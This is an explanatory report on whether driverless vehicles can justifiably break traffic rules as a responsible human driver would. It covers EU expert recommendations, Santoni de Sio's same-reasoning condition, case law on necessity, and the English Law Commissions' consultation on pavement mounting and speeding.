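# Can a driverless vehicle break traffic rules for the reasons a responsible human driver would?

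## The question and the terms it uses

A car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a two-lane road. The lane is narrow, and a solid center line forbids drivers to cross into the oncoming lane, which is empty for as far as the driver can see. Many careful drivers would follow for a while, check the road ahead again, and then cross the line to pass the cyclist with plenty of room. This breaks a traffic rule, but few people would blame them.

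Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, adapted this scene from a video of a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta, software that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. The road had a double solid yellow line, and the car obeyed the law by staying behind the cyclist for a long time, even though the opposite lane was visibly empty. This may not have been good for the cyclist, since Suryana and colleagues also cite research in which long, close following made cyclists uncomfortable and raised their sense of risk.

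Could a driverless vehicle cross the line in such a case for the reasons a responsible driver would? A "responsible driver" here is careful, skilled and considerate, unlike the typical driver, who often speeds. Crossing the line is an example of non-compliance, which means any breach of a traffic rule, justified or not.

Under the first global regulation on automated driving, a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its maker must demonstrate that it complies with traffic rules (UN News, 2026). Competent human drivers sometimes break traffic rules, so the two requirements can conflict in the cyclist scene. The human standard is also rather loose. A proposed amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a "competent and careful" driver is, without presuming that any one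 approach is better than the rest.

The conflict arises because strictly obeying traffic rules is not always the safest course. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that the law gives human drivers discretion through phrases such as "due care" and "reasonable consideration". Drivers exercise that discretion based on experience, training and a general understanding of the road. A vehicle with the same discretion would have to estimate the risks of complying and of not complying, then choose the safer option, a task Reed and colleagues call "far from trivial".

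### What an automated vehicle is and how it drives

An automated vehicle has an automated driving system that does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions, with no human watching the road. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the terms for EU approval of these systems, defines such a system as the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated operating conditions. That task does not include choosing the destination.

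A driverless vehicle's system usually works in four steps, repeated many times a second. It first perceives its surroundings, using cameras, radar and often laser scanners to identify road users, lane markings and signs. It then predicts where the other road users will be over the next few seconds. In the planning step it compares possible paths and speeds and chooses one, and finally it acts by steering, accelerating or braking. The EU regulation distinguishes functions that take milliseconds, such as small steering corrections, from functions that take seconds, such as overtaking. A decision to cross a solid line belongs to the slower group and is part of planning. In some newer designs, however, a single neural network turns sensor data directly into driving actions with no explicit reasoning in between, so there may be no separate planning step for an engineer to inspect.

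### Recommendation 4 and its three options

In 2019 the European Commission convened fourteen independent experts in ethics, law, philosophy and vehicle technology to advise it on driverless mobility. Their report, by Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, contains twenty recommendations, and the fourth deals with breaking traffic rules. It starts from the premise that traffic rules are a means to road safety and have no value as an end in themselves. If that is so, the pursuit of safety may sometimes call for non-compliance. The experts asked policymakers and researchers to work out, using data from manufacturers, which of three responses suits which situation:

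- change the traffic rule, so that the vehicle can act safely without breaking it;
- have the vehicle hand over control, so that a human can decide whether to break the rule;
- let the vehicle break the rule itself, provided it can explain why, and leave the courts to judge afterwards whether safety justified the breach.

France has tried the first of these in a case almost identical to the cyclist scene. A decree of July 2015 amended the highway code so that drivers may straddle a solid line when they pass a cyclist. The official leaflet, *Permettre le chevauchement de la ligne continue pour doubler un cycliste* (2015), explains that motor vehicles are often much faster than bicycles, so the cyclist's safety should come first, even if the driver has to go over the line to leave enough space. A vehicle that straddles the line for this purpose breaks no rule, so nobody needs to examine the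 reasons for it. But the exception covers only straddling, and only to pass a cycle. Someone had to foresee the case and write it down, and Reed and colleagues doubt that legislators or programmers could do so for everything that happens on a road.

Bonnefon and colleagues insist that a human who takes over, whether in the vehicle or in a remote centre, must have enough time and information to decide responsibly. The task must also be one that people are suited to and that this person has been trained for. The cyclist scene is an easy case because the car can keep following at low speed while the person decides, whereas a sudden obstacle leaves no time for that.

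That leaves the vehicle's own decision. The experts added that the pursuit of comfort or efficiency never justifies non-compliance, so a vehicle may not cross the line to save its passenger two minutes. This restriction can be hard to apply. Specialists whose views appear in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) defended passing the cyclist on grounds of safety, but also because it was more comfortable and kept traffic moving, and they did not rank these reasons. Recommendation 4 would rule out some of them. It is also unclear whether the cyclist's own unease counts as a matter of comfort or of safety, since it is a kind of discomfort that comes from a sense of danger. Bonnefon and colleagues do not say whose comfort they had in mind.

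The experts called for research into how far one can reasonably expect "an intelligent non-human system" to interpret a legal, ethical or social norm and balance it against another norm, value or principle. They did not claim that a machine could make such decisions well. Their vocabulary shows some of the same uncertainty. In the glossary they reserve "agent" for human beings, who act on intentions, beliefs and desires, but in discussing Recommendation 4 they describe vehicles that "choose" not to comply and explain their decisions.

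### Santoni de Sio's condition

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio was a member of the group and its rapporteur. A year later he returned to Recommendation 4 in his own paper, *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (Santoni de Sio, 2021), which presents his view and not necessarily the group's. The paper begins with the legal principle of necessity, which allows a human driver to break a rule when that is the only reasonable way to avoid something worse. He then interprets the three options using the idea of meaningful human control. On this view, a system is under control when it responds to the relevant reasons of identifiable people who can answer for it.

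On this view, the options differ in whose reasons the vehicle follows, and Santoni de Sio puts them in order, which the expert group had not done. Sometimes the system should respond to the judgement of a person, in the car or supervising it, who is best placed to judge whether a breach is needed. Where that is impossible, the vehicle may decide for itself, but only if it meets the same-reasoning condition: the decision must be "demonstrably" governed by "the same principles and reasoning that would govern a responsible human decision". If both courses prove too difficult, lawmakers can change the rule, which gives control to them and, through them, to the citizens they represent.

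The condition is stricter than anything in Recommendation 4. Under the recommendation, the vehicle acts and explains its decision, which a court may then judge much as it would a human driver's. Santoni de Sio's condition concerns whether the vehicle should have the power to decide at all, so someone has to examine its reasoning before it meets the cyclist. He did not say that any machine could meet the condition, and he called the extent to which machines of the foreseeable future will be capable of such ethical evaluation a "very hotly debated topic".

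### Three readings of "the same principles and reasoning"

The answer depends largely on what it means for a vehicle's decision to follow the same reasoning as a person's, which can be read in at least three ways. Santoni de Sio does not separate these readings. This report separates and names them only to sort the cases that follow.

The weakest reading, behavioural match, requires only that the vehicle do what a responsible driver would do. For example, a vehicle might be programmed to pass any slow object after following it for twenty seconds, if the oncoming lane is empty. In the cyclist scene, this vehicle waits, crosses the line and pulls back in, just as the careful driver does. If the cyclist puts out an arm to turn across the road, the careful driver stays back, but the vehicle still pulls out because its program has no rule to wait when a cyclist signals. So the vehicle matched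 the driver's behaviour in the first case without acting for the driver's reasons.

A perception error can also lead a vehicle to match a responsible driver's behaviour without sharing the driver's reasons, though this case is less obvious. A vehicle whose cameras mistake the solid line for a broken one will also pass the cyclist, and the manoeuvre will look perfect from outside, but the vehicle never weighed the rule against anything. When Suryana and colleagues tested AI models on the cyclist scene, they required a model to acknowledge that overtaking would break the law, so that a decision to overtake could not come from ignorance of the rule.

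On the middle reading, reason-tracking, the vehicle's behaviour changes with the considerations a responsible driver would heed. Such a vehicle holds back for the outstretched arm, a lorry in the distance or a crest that hides the road, and it stays behind if the cyclist is about to turn off anyway. It treats the solid line as a reason against crossing, so it stays in its lane when there is room to pass there. Reason-tracking is a pattern over many variations of the scene, so a single good manoeuvre is weak evidence of it.

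Even so, that vehicle might not understand why any of this matters. Engineers decided what it measures and how much each measurement counts. Leaving a wider gap beside the bicycle improves a score, but the software may have no grasp of what a collision would mean for the cyclist. The strongest reading of the question requires moral understanding, which means the vehicle would have to grasp why the considerations matter and act because of them. Without that understanding, it fails on this reading. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever have such understanding, and about whether a road user should care if the driving is otherwise the same.

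Santoni de Sio's text gives some support to more than one reading. Behavioural match fits it badly, because a condition on "principles and reasoning" would be an odd way to ask only for correct manoeuvres. His account of control as responsiveness to reasons favours reason-tracking, but he then speaks of machines engaging in "ethical evaluation", which sounds like more than a well-tuned response to arms and lorries. If he meant moral understanding, leaving the decision to the vehicle may be only a theoretical option, at least for now. Reason-tracking seems the most useful reading for judging actual vehicles, because it is demanding but engineers can still test for it.

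The readings may also predict different behaviour on the road, in situations that nobody prepared for. Reed and colleagues argue that a vehicle that learns its behaviour from training examples does not learn the values behind that behaviour, and so has no principles to apply in a new situation. If they are right, a vehicle that only matches good drivers will eventually fail to act as they would. Their argument does not settle whether thorough reason-tracking would be enough to handle unfamiliar situations, or whether that would take something closer to understanding.

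### Why "demonstrably" is a separate demand

A vehicle could satisfy the same-reasoning condition without anyone being able to show it. For example, a large neural network might respond to all the right considerations even though its makers cannot say how. A vehicle could also give an admirable justification for a decision it reached in some other way. Santoni de Sio's word "demonstrably" rules out both cases, and the evidence it requires depends on how one reads the condition.

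An assessor can test for behavioural match by comparing records of what the vehicle did with what good drivers do in the same places. Testing for reason-tracking requires an experiment in which the assessor changes one consideration, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the decision changes. Suryana and colleagues varied the time to a collision with an oncoming car, the presence of a car behind and the length of the wait in this way. It is much harder to say what would demonstrate moral understanding, because a vehicle without it might pass every experiment of this kind.

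A vehicle's own explanation may not be reliable evidence of why it broke a rule, though Recommendation 4 relies on it. In 2021, Reed and colleagues held that a system trained on examples could not explain or justify its actions at all. Driving models now produce fluent explanations in ordinary language, but Suryana and colleagues cite studies in which language models' explanations did not reliably reflect how the models had reached their answers. If a vehicle's explanation is a rationalisation, a court that relied on it could excuse a breach for reasons that had no influence on the vehicle.

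Legal and organisational arrangements can also be obstacles. Santoni de Sio notes that they can be as opaque as any algorithm if they give the people who built a system no occasion to account for it. Bonnefon and colleagues likewise place the duty to explain on people and organisations, even though Recommendation 4 refers to the vehicle explaining itself. They also want every decision not to comply with traffic rules recorded, with due regard for privacy, so that others can analyse it later.

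The 2022 text of the EU regulation requires an automated driving system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it drives in. The system must also record when it intentionally crosses a lane line, together with the reason "as appropriate", but it has to store that entry only if, within the next thirty seconds, the vehicle starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision, abandons a lane change or triggers its crash recorder. A vehicle that crosses a solid line to pass a cyclist and drives on without any of these events need not keep a record of the crossing.

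## When a human driver is right to break a traffic rule

To check whether a vehicle breaks rules for the reasons a responsible driver would, we need to know what those reasons are. Court judgments are a good source, because a judge who excuses a breach has to give reasons. Civil courts decide whether a person who broke a rule was careless, and so owes or loses compensation. Criminal courts decide whether the person deserves punishment, and in England they excuse far fewer breaches than civil courts do.

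### When obeying the rule is more dangerous

One Sunday evening in December, Anna Tedla and her brother John Bachek were walking east along Sunrise Highway in New York State, pushing baby carriages loaded with junk and wood. It was dark, and according to trial testimony, Bachek, who was deaf and mute, was carrying a lighted lantern. The highway had two roadways separated by a strip of soft grass, and no footpath. Since 1933 a state law had required pedestrians to keep left of the center line so that they would face oncoming traffic, but Tedla and Bachek were on the right, with the traffic behind them. A passing car hit them, injuring Tedla and killing her brother.

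The jury found the driver solely to blame. On appeal, the defendants argued that walking on the wrong side was negligent as a matter of law, whatever the circumstances, and that this barred any compensation. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), the New York Court of Appeals rejected that argument by five votes to two. A state policeman had testified that very few cars were going east that evening, while westbound traffic was very heavy. Keeping left, as the law required, would have put the pair among the westbound cars. Judge Lehman, writing for the majority, refused to believe that the legislature had intended a pedestrian safety law to put pedestrians in greater danger.

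Lehman limited the ruling by keeping the strict approach for laws that prescribe a safeguard, such as lights on a vehicle. Obeying such a law cannot add to the danger, so anyone who leaves the lights off is negligent, even if the lights seemed pointless at the time. A rule of the road, by contrast, lets people know where to expect each other, "at least under usual circumstances". In unusual circumstances, strict obedience can cause the accident that the rule exists to prevent. A person who departs from the rule without good cause is still at fault. The two dissenting judges relied on an earlier case about a vehicle without lights and would have treated the pedestrians' breach in the same way.

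The rule against crossing a solid center line is one of the rules of the road. Lehman quoted a legal commentary on a situation much like the one with the cyclist. According to the commentary, a law requiring everyone to drive on the right may allow an exception when moving to the other side is likely to prevent an accident. He also quoted a legal encyclopedia, according to which a person who follows such a rule too rigidly may be at fault for an injury that departing from it would have avoided.

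The opinion contains nothing about why Tedla and Bachek walked where they did. They may have compared the traffic and chosen the quieter roadway, or walked there out of habit. The majority compared the dangers of the two roadways and did not inquire into motives, so it would have been enough for the pair to walk where a careful person would have walked.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, later put the point in general form in the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of case law that American courts often consult. Under section 14, a person who breaks a safety law and causes the kind of accident that the law was designed to prevent is negligent, unless there is an excuse. Section 15 lists five excuses:

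- the breach was reasonable given the person's childhood, physical disability or incapacity;
- the person took reasonable care in trying to comply;
- the person neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the law apply;
- the law's requirements reached the public in a confusing form;
- complying would have involved a greater risk of physical harm, to the person or to others, than not complying.

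The excuse in Tedla's case was that obeying the rule would have been riskier than breaking it, and this is the excuse that fits a deliberate crossing of a solid line. Only the risk of physical harm counts, so a passenger's lost time does not, and a cyclist's unease counts only if it reflects real danger. But the excuse does not require an emergency, and its wording does not require the difference in risk to be large.

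This excuse may also protect manufacturers. In *My Car Broke the Law*, a post from the *Michigan Technology Law Review*, Philip Brown imagines an automated vehicle that can merge safely onto a crowded highway only by exceeding the speed limit by one mile per hour. He expects that a court would probably find the manufacturer negligent simply because the vehicle broke the law. That may be too pessimistic, because the obedient vehicle in his example has to brake hard where nobody expects it, which seems to create a greater risk of physical harm.

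### Necessity in the criminal courts

The leading English case on necessity as a defence for drivers began when a driver named Willer met a gang of twenty to thirty youths in a narrow road. One of them shouted that he would kill Willer, and another threatened his passenger. Willer tried to turn the car round, but the youths surrounded it and banged on it, and one dived onto a passenger in the back. Willer then drove onto the pavement and through a small gap into the front of a shopping precinct, at about ten miles an hour. When he realised that another passenger was missing, he drove slowly back. He then went to the police station, with a youth still fighting in the back of the car, and reported what had happened.

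The prosecution charged Willer with reckless driving. The trial judge ruled that he could not plead necessity, partly because the gang was no longer besieging him on the return journey, and Willer changed his plea to guilty. He received an absolute discharge, meaning no punishment, but also ten penalty points. The appeal judges in *Regina v Willer (Mark Edward)* held in 1986 that the conviction was unsafe. They said the jury should have decided whether Willer was "wholly driven by force of circumstances" to do what he did on the way out, the way back or both. They preferred to call this defence duress, and later judges named it "duress of circumstances". The appeal judges did not rule that Willer was right to use the pavement.

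Two years later, in *R v Conway* (1988), the Court of Appeal set the limits of the defence. Conway had driven off at speed when two plain-clothes police officers ran towards his car. His passenger had narrowly escaped a shooting a few weeks earlier, and Conway said he thought the men were killers. The judges held that necessity can excuse reckless driving only if the driver acted to avoid death or serious bodily harm to himself or someone else. They quashed the conviction because nobody had asked the jury to consider this defence, although they thought the jury would probably have convicted him anyway.

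English judges now mainly ask whether the driver acted because they reasonably believed death or serious injury would otherwise follow, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have done the same. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Defences* (2018) sets out both questions, along with an older formula from the jurist James Fitzjames Stephen. Under that formula, the driver may do no more than is reasonably necessary and may not inflict harm disproportionate to the harm avoided.

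The danger need not have been real, provided that the driver had good reason to believe in it. In *Regina v Martin (Colin)* (1988), a disqualified driver took his stepson to work because his wife was threatening suicide if he refused. The judges wanted the jury to consider the threat as he perceived it, and whether his response was reasonable and proportionate. It is unclear how this would apply to a driverless vehicle that swerves across a line to avoid an obstacle that is not there. Courts judge a person's mistake by what a reasonable person might have believed, but there is no settled idea of what counts as a reasonable mistake by a camera.

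The driver must also have had no reasonable lawful alternative. Anne Mullally, who was well over the alcohol limit, drove away from her sister's home after the sister's partner had assaulted her. The magistrates acquitted her. The High Court judges in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Mullally* (2006) accepted that her fear was genuine and did not criticise her for driving off at first. But she kept driving for about half a mile after learning that the police had arrived, when she could have turned to them for help. A driver can therefore lose the excuse partway through a journey. A driverless vehicle that can stop safely and call a human operator often has a lawful alternative that Willer did not have.

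Breaking the rule must also be a sensible way to avoid the danger, so the danger has to explain the particular breach and not just why the driver was on the road. *Director of Public Prosecutions v Hicks* (LCCSA, 2002), a note from an association of London solicitors, describes a father who drove after drinking too much in order to buy medicine for his sick daughter. His defence failed because either she was in no serious danger or the medicine would not have removed it. In an earlier case, a driver named Denton claimed necessity while insisting that he had driven carefully. The judges answered that any necessity was "to drive, not to drive recklessly", words that the Court of Appeal later quoted in Conway's case.

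Courts can be more generous than these tests suggest. *Phil Williams defends acquitted mercy dash motorist* (2012), published by No5, the defence barrister's chambers, reports the case of James Pipe, whom a police officer clocked at 106 mph while he was driving a fourteen-year-old boy with a serious football injury to hospital. Pipe had waited more than half an hour for an ambulance. Magistrates rejected his defence because the injury did not threaten the boy's life, but a High Court judge held that they had misunderstood the law and quashed the conviction. The ruling stretches the idea of avoiding serious injury, because the boy was already injured and speed could at most shorten his pain or keep the damage from getting worse.

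Under the *Choice of evils* section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, conduct is justifiable if the person believes it necessary to avoid an imminent harm greater than the one the broken law is meant to prevent. This covers harms short of serious injury, but it does not apply where the law already provides an exception for the situation. English judges reasoned similarly in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Harris* in 1994. They held that a police driver could not plead necessity for crossing a red light, because the traffic regulations already set out what care an emergency driver must take when doing so. Hoffheimer finds in *Codifying Necessity* that, unlike Hawaii, the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, despite its privileged place in academic discussion.

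The English defence does not cover the cyclist case, because nobody faces death or serious injury and the driver can lawfully stay behind the bicycle. The *Restatement*'s excuse might apply if following closely is more dangerous than passing. So the legal principle Santoni de Sio began with covers only part of what careful drivers do, and a driver who crosses the line after waiting behind a cyclist depends mostly on the police tolerating it.

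The English test gets closer than *Tedla* to the same-reasoning condition. It requires the driver to have acted *because* of what he believed, so someone who mounts a pavement on a whim and only later learns that a gang was round the corner has no defence.

### Why a responsible driver does not start from scratch

Willer's case was unusual, and on most journeys a responsible driver never asks whether a rule is worth obeying. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers one explanation in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999). He argues that a rule gives people a reason to do what it requires and also an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on some of their reasons for doing otherwise.

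Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains the idea with a promise to meet a friend for lunch. When the day comes, I am a little tired, and a neighbour invites me to a pleasant brunch. These are still real reasons to skip lunch, but the promise excludes them, which means that I should not break it because of them. It does not exclude an elderly relative's urgent need for help, which may defeat the promise. I may also think about the brunch as much as I like, provided that I do not break my promise because of it.

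A solid line can work in the same way, ruling out being late, being bored or wanting to get ahead of the next car as reasons to cross it, but not a danger to the cyclist. The European experts' restriction, that comfort and efficiency never justify non-compliance, has the same form. Even so, the passenger's two minutes still have value, and a driver who waits behind the bicycle loses them.

Excluding a reason is different from giving it a low weight. Suppose that a vehicle's planning software assigns a penalty of 10 points for crossing a solid line and 1 point for every minute the passenger is delayed. After 10 minutes behind the cyclist, the penalty for delay exceeds the penalty for crossing, so the software favors crossing even though nothing on the road has changed. For a driver who excludes delay as a reason, no delay is long enough to justify crossing. An assessor could test whether a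 vehicle excludes delay by lengthening the delay and keeping everything else the same.

Himma (2024) disputes Raz's account, arguing in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. An engineer who agrees with Himma could give delay a weight of zero whenever the vehicle's software evaluates crossing a line. The vehicle would then pass the assessor's test, so the philosophical dispute may make little difference on the middle reading, reason-tracking.

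The legal theorist Frederick Schauer was interested in why a rule should bind when it does not serve its purpose. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that fits most cases but not all. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. Someone who treats the age limit as a rule, rather than as a rule of thumb to set aside whenever it doesn't fit, has a reason to follow it even in those cases.

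Schauer defends this apparent stubbornness by treating rules largely as a way to allocate power. A police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 mph decides how fast a car was going, but not what the limit should be or which speeding drivers had a good enough reason. An instruction to "ensure safe driving" would let her decide those things too. By the same logic, a driver who crosses a solid line whenever the road looks clear takes over a decision that belongs to the highway authority, which may know about a hidden driveway or a history of crashes there.

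Other road users also depend on the rule. An oncoming driver takes the bend at a certain speed because she expects other cars to stay on their side of the line. Reed and colleagues stress how much safety depends on vehicles behaving predictably, and they cite a study in which other vehicles struck automated ones from behind 4.8 times as often as they struck human-driven ones. The study's author suspected that the way the automated vehicles stopped at intersections was partly to blame. If most drivers don't follow a rule strictly, a vehicle that does can be as surprising as one that breaks it.

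Schauer argues that legal rules in the systems he knows best have "presumptive" force, which strong enough considerations can overcome. He was describing courts, but the description also fits the driver in the cyclist scene. She stays behind the line by default and reconsiders only when something unusual gives her reason to. A vehicle that recalculates many times a second whether to cross the line, and crosses whenever crossing comes out slightly better, reasons differently from her, even if it crosses at the same moment.

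### The case for counting only expected harm

Some would say the vehicle's method is better. If traffic rules exist only to prevent harm, obeying one when breaking it would be safer puts someone at needless risk. Reed and colleagues hold that a vehicle should break a rule when doing so carries the lower overall risk. People may need firm rules because they are in a hurry, judge gaps badly and find it easy to excuse themselves. Heuer notes that, for Raz, excluding reasons from a decision could be justified by saving labour, time or anxiety. A computer that can compare hundreds of possible manoeuvres without getting tired has less need of such savings.

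The calculation could also include the value of the rule itself. Schauer calls this "rule-sensitive particularism", which means deciding each case on its merits but counting the benefit of having a rule that people can rely on as one of those merits. A vehicle built this way would count the surprise to oncoming drivers as a reason not to cross the line, so it would cross less often than a vehicle that left out the rule's value.

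A driverless vehicle acts on an estimate of harm, which may be wrong. If it estimates the risk of following at 1.1 in a million and the risk of passing at 1.0 in a million, the difference is probably smaller than the error in either estimate. A software fault would also repeat the same mistake in every vehicle that runs the software, unlike a single human driver's misjudgement of a gap. Requiring a wide margin of safety before the vehicle breaks any rule would reduce this problem and make the vehicle behave more like a responsible driver.

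The expected-harm view also fits poorly with Santoni de Sio's condition. If Reed and colleagues are right that a machine should reason differently from a human driver because it calculates better, that is an argument for dropping the condition. Building a vehicle to their plan would not be enough to meet it.

### Responsible drivers and typical ones

A vehicle also doesn't meet the condition by copying what most people do. British law measures driving against that of a "competent and careful" driver, and plenty of ordinary driving falls short. Reed and colleagues point out that people's lapses and small breaches usually have no legal consequences, because nobody sees them or the police only give a warning. According to Brown's post, British police generally follow a tolerance of 10% plus 2 mph, which comes to 35 mph where the limit is 30. Brown also mentions a proposal to allow automated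 vehicles a similar margin so that they move as other drivers expect.

Such a tolerance shows what the police will overlook, but it gives nobody a reason to drive at 35. Pipe and a commuter who is late for work both exceed the limit, but only Pipe could offer a reason that a court would consider. A vehicle that learned its speeds from ordinary traffic would speed as the commuter does, with whatever added danger that brings to pedestrians. There is a safety argument for keeping pace with surrounding traffic in some places, such as Brown's crowded highway, but it has to be made for those places specifically. An automated vehicle also records its own speed, so the authorities could in principle detect every small breach that they now miss in human drivers.

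Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, have proposed holding the "computer driver" to the duty of care that the law already imposes on people. If an attentive, sober human would have avoided a crash, the computer driver would be negligent and the manufacturer would be responsible. A good average safety record over millions of miles would be no defence. An advantage of the proposal is that courts know how to apply this standard, and they could presumably apply the *Restatement*'s excuses too. But courts would judge the conduct after a crash, which is too late to meet Santoni de Sio's condition.

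### Can a programmed decision be necessary?

In a 2017 paper on unavoidable crashes, Santoni de Sio doubted that the law of necessity carries over easily to decisions that people program in advance. Part of the difficulty is the difference between a justification and an excuse. A justified act was the right thing to do, while an excused act may have been wrong, but in circumstances that make it unfair to blame the person. The Crown Prosecution Service treats necessity in English driving cases as an excuse, so prosecutors have to consider how a person of "reasonable firmness" would have responded to the pressure.

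Willer had only a few moments to act while a stranger attacked his passenger in the back seat. An engineer writes a vehicle's instructions for crossing solid lines months in advance, with time to consult colleagues and lawyers. No threat is overpowering the engineer's will, and it is hard to see what it would mean for a threat to overpower the vehicle's. The allowance that courts make for human weakness under pressure therefore provides little excuse for either the engineer or the vehicle.

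A justification like Hawaii's looks more promising, since it compares the harm avoided with the harm that the broken law guards against. But the danger must be imminent, which it may be when the vehicle is on the road but never is when an engineer writes its instructions. The Hawaii Revised Statutes also restrict the defence for anyone who recklessly or negligently caused the situation, which could affect a manufacturer whose vehicle followed too closely and then had to swerve across the line. A court would also have to decide whether to judge the single crossing or the instruction behind it, which may send thousands of vehicles over solid lines, some of them unnecessarily.

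## England: mounting the pavement for an ambulance

On a narrow English street, an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind a car that has no room to pull over. The driver checks that the pavement is clear, puts two wheels over the kerb at walking pace and waits for the ambulance to pass. Driving on the pavement is normally an offence, but few people would call this bad driving. In a joint consultation in 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which review the law and recommend reforms, asked whether an automated vehicle should do the same, "just like a human driver would in an emergency situation".

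### What the law allows a human driver

Section 34(1) of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive on a footpath without lawful authority. Under section 34(4), a court may not convict drivers who prove that they did so to save life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission noted in their 2018 consultation paper that there is very little case law on this exception, mainly because prosecutors bring only the cases they think appropriate.

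Making way for an ambulance probably falls within the exception, although the driver saves nobody herself and does not know how ill the patient is. A second law, section 72 of the Highways Act 1835, forbids driving "wilfully" on a footpath in England and has no written exceptions. The Highway Code, the official guide for road users, advises drivers letting an emergency vehicle through to "avoid mounting the kerb", which is weaker than a ban. A human driver can tolerate this legal uncertainty because a prosecutor is very unlikely to charge her. A developer has to decide in advance what thousands of vehicles will do, and prosecutors' leniency is a poor basis for that decision.

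Like the necessity defence, this exception depends on why the driver acted, so it would not cover a vehicle that drifted onto the pavement through a camera error just as an ambulance arrived. If the vehicle mounted the pavement because it was programmed to make way for ambulances, it is unclear whose purpose a court should consider. The engineers who wrote the instruction meant to help ambulances in general, but they did not know about this particular ambulance.

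### What the commissions asked, and the answers

The commissions used three sample questions to explore when automated vehicles should be allowed, or even required, to depart from the rules of the road. The first was whether a vehicle should be programmed to mount the pavement if necessary to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle pass or keep traffic moving. The second was whether it should ever be allowed to exceed the speed limit within the margin the police tolerate. The third was whether it should be allowed to "edge through" a group of pedestrians, so that anyone who did not move "faces some chance of being injured".

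Of the 178 responses to the consultation, 124 addressed the pavement question. According to the Scottish Law Commission and Law Commission's analysis, 70 of the 124 (56%) expressly supported mounting the pavement for an emergency vehicle, 64 (52%) to avoid a collision, and 46 (37%) to keep traffic moving. Insurers, law firms, charities, developers and interested individuals chose to take part, so these figures do not measure public opinion, but they show that people who had thought about the question were far from agreement.

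Supporters mostly argued that an automated vehicle should have the same options as a human driver. Transport for London, for example, wanted vehicles to be able to make "judgement calls in unusual situations". The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, said the public already accepts a hierarchy of rules, in which a driver may use an empty pavement to avoid a child in the road. In the consultation paper, the commissions had raised a similar concern, comparing rigid programming to a public official who applies a policy regardless of the facts of the case.

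The most detailed objections came from Transport Systems Catapult, a transport research agency. It expected that swerving would very rarely be better than braking on streets with a 30 mph limit. A vehicle's sensors might not cover enough of the pavement, people could step out of gardens or buildings, and hitting the kerb could make the vehicle hard to control. A ban would also reassure people that no automated vehicle would swerve into them. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a road safety charity, doubted that a vehicle could assess both the road and the pavement quickly and accurately enough to choose safely between them.

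These objections are much stronger against a sudden swerve than against making way for an ambulance, when the vehicle can stop, check the pavement and creep over the kerb. The road safety charity Brake opposed any sudden manoeuvre onto the pavement but accepted a slow one to let an emergency vehicle pass, if the manufacturer had first shown that it was safe. But some pedestrians cannot get out of the way even of a vehicle moving at walking pace. A respondent to a poll by Disability Equality Scotland pointed out that deaf and blind people might not know that an emergency vehicle was there.

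The Metropolitan Police instead wanted vehicles programmed always to obey the law, with any departure left to the "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over the driving. Under that approach, a vehicle could mount the pavement for an ambulance only if such a person were on board. Some consultees thought the problem would disappear because ambulances would warn vehicles by radio long before arriving.

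The European experts' view that efficiency never justifies breaking traffic rules had support even from industry. Wayve, a British developer of automated driving, considered that mounting the pavement to keep traffic moving had nothing to do with public safety. The law firm DAC Beachcroft warned of gridlock if automated vehicles could not do it. Gridlock is a real problem and could itself delay ambulances.

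The 123 people and organisations that answered the speed question split almost evenly, with about 60 thinking that an automated vehicle should never exceed the limit. Amey, an infrastructure company, gave the example of a vehicle that is overtaking a lorry on a motorway when it detects a broken-down lorry ahead in its own lane. It may have to speed up to pass the first lorry in time. The Parliamentary Advisory Council said in response to such examples that vehicles should be programmed to avoid these situations. Motorists were more permissive. In a poll of 2,201 motorists by the RAC, a motoring organisation, 85% would let an automated vehicle speed for safety and 68% to maintain traffic flow.

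Programmers have to interpret even a speed limit before a computer can apply it. The commissions cited an American experiment in which 52 programmers received the same speed data from a drive of just over an hour and wrote code to count the violations. Their counts ranged from 0 to 932. Some had been told to follow the letter of the law and others its intent, and they also made different assumptions about tolerances and about where one violation ended and the next began.

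Of the 125 respondents who addressed whether a driverless vehicle should edge through pedestrians, around 60 were strongly against it and around 30 argued for it, mostly with safeguards. Charles Fox, who studies these encounters using game theory, argued that a vehicle known to be completely safe would never get anywhere because people would learn that they could always step in front of it. He said it would need to pose a small but credible threat. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately letting the vehicle touch them. The same problem arises if a vehicle needs to mount the pavement for an ambulance and someone is standing in the way.

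### What British law now tells a developer

After reading the responses, the commissions concluded that nobody could write a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation. They left open whether British developers should program a vehicle to mount the kerb, and suggested a forum in which developers and regulators would discuss how existing rules apply to automated vehicles. The forum would also help the public understand when a vehicle might cross a white line or mount the pavement. The model was a working group in Singapore, where official guidance already ranked safety above traffic flow when rules conflict.

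The commissions' final report, published in January 2022, addressed safety more generally. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the commissions had proposed three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. Consultees disagreed about which to adopt, so the commissions recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard. Any of the three would help a regulator judge a vehicle's driving as a whole, but none would settle whether a particular breach was justified.

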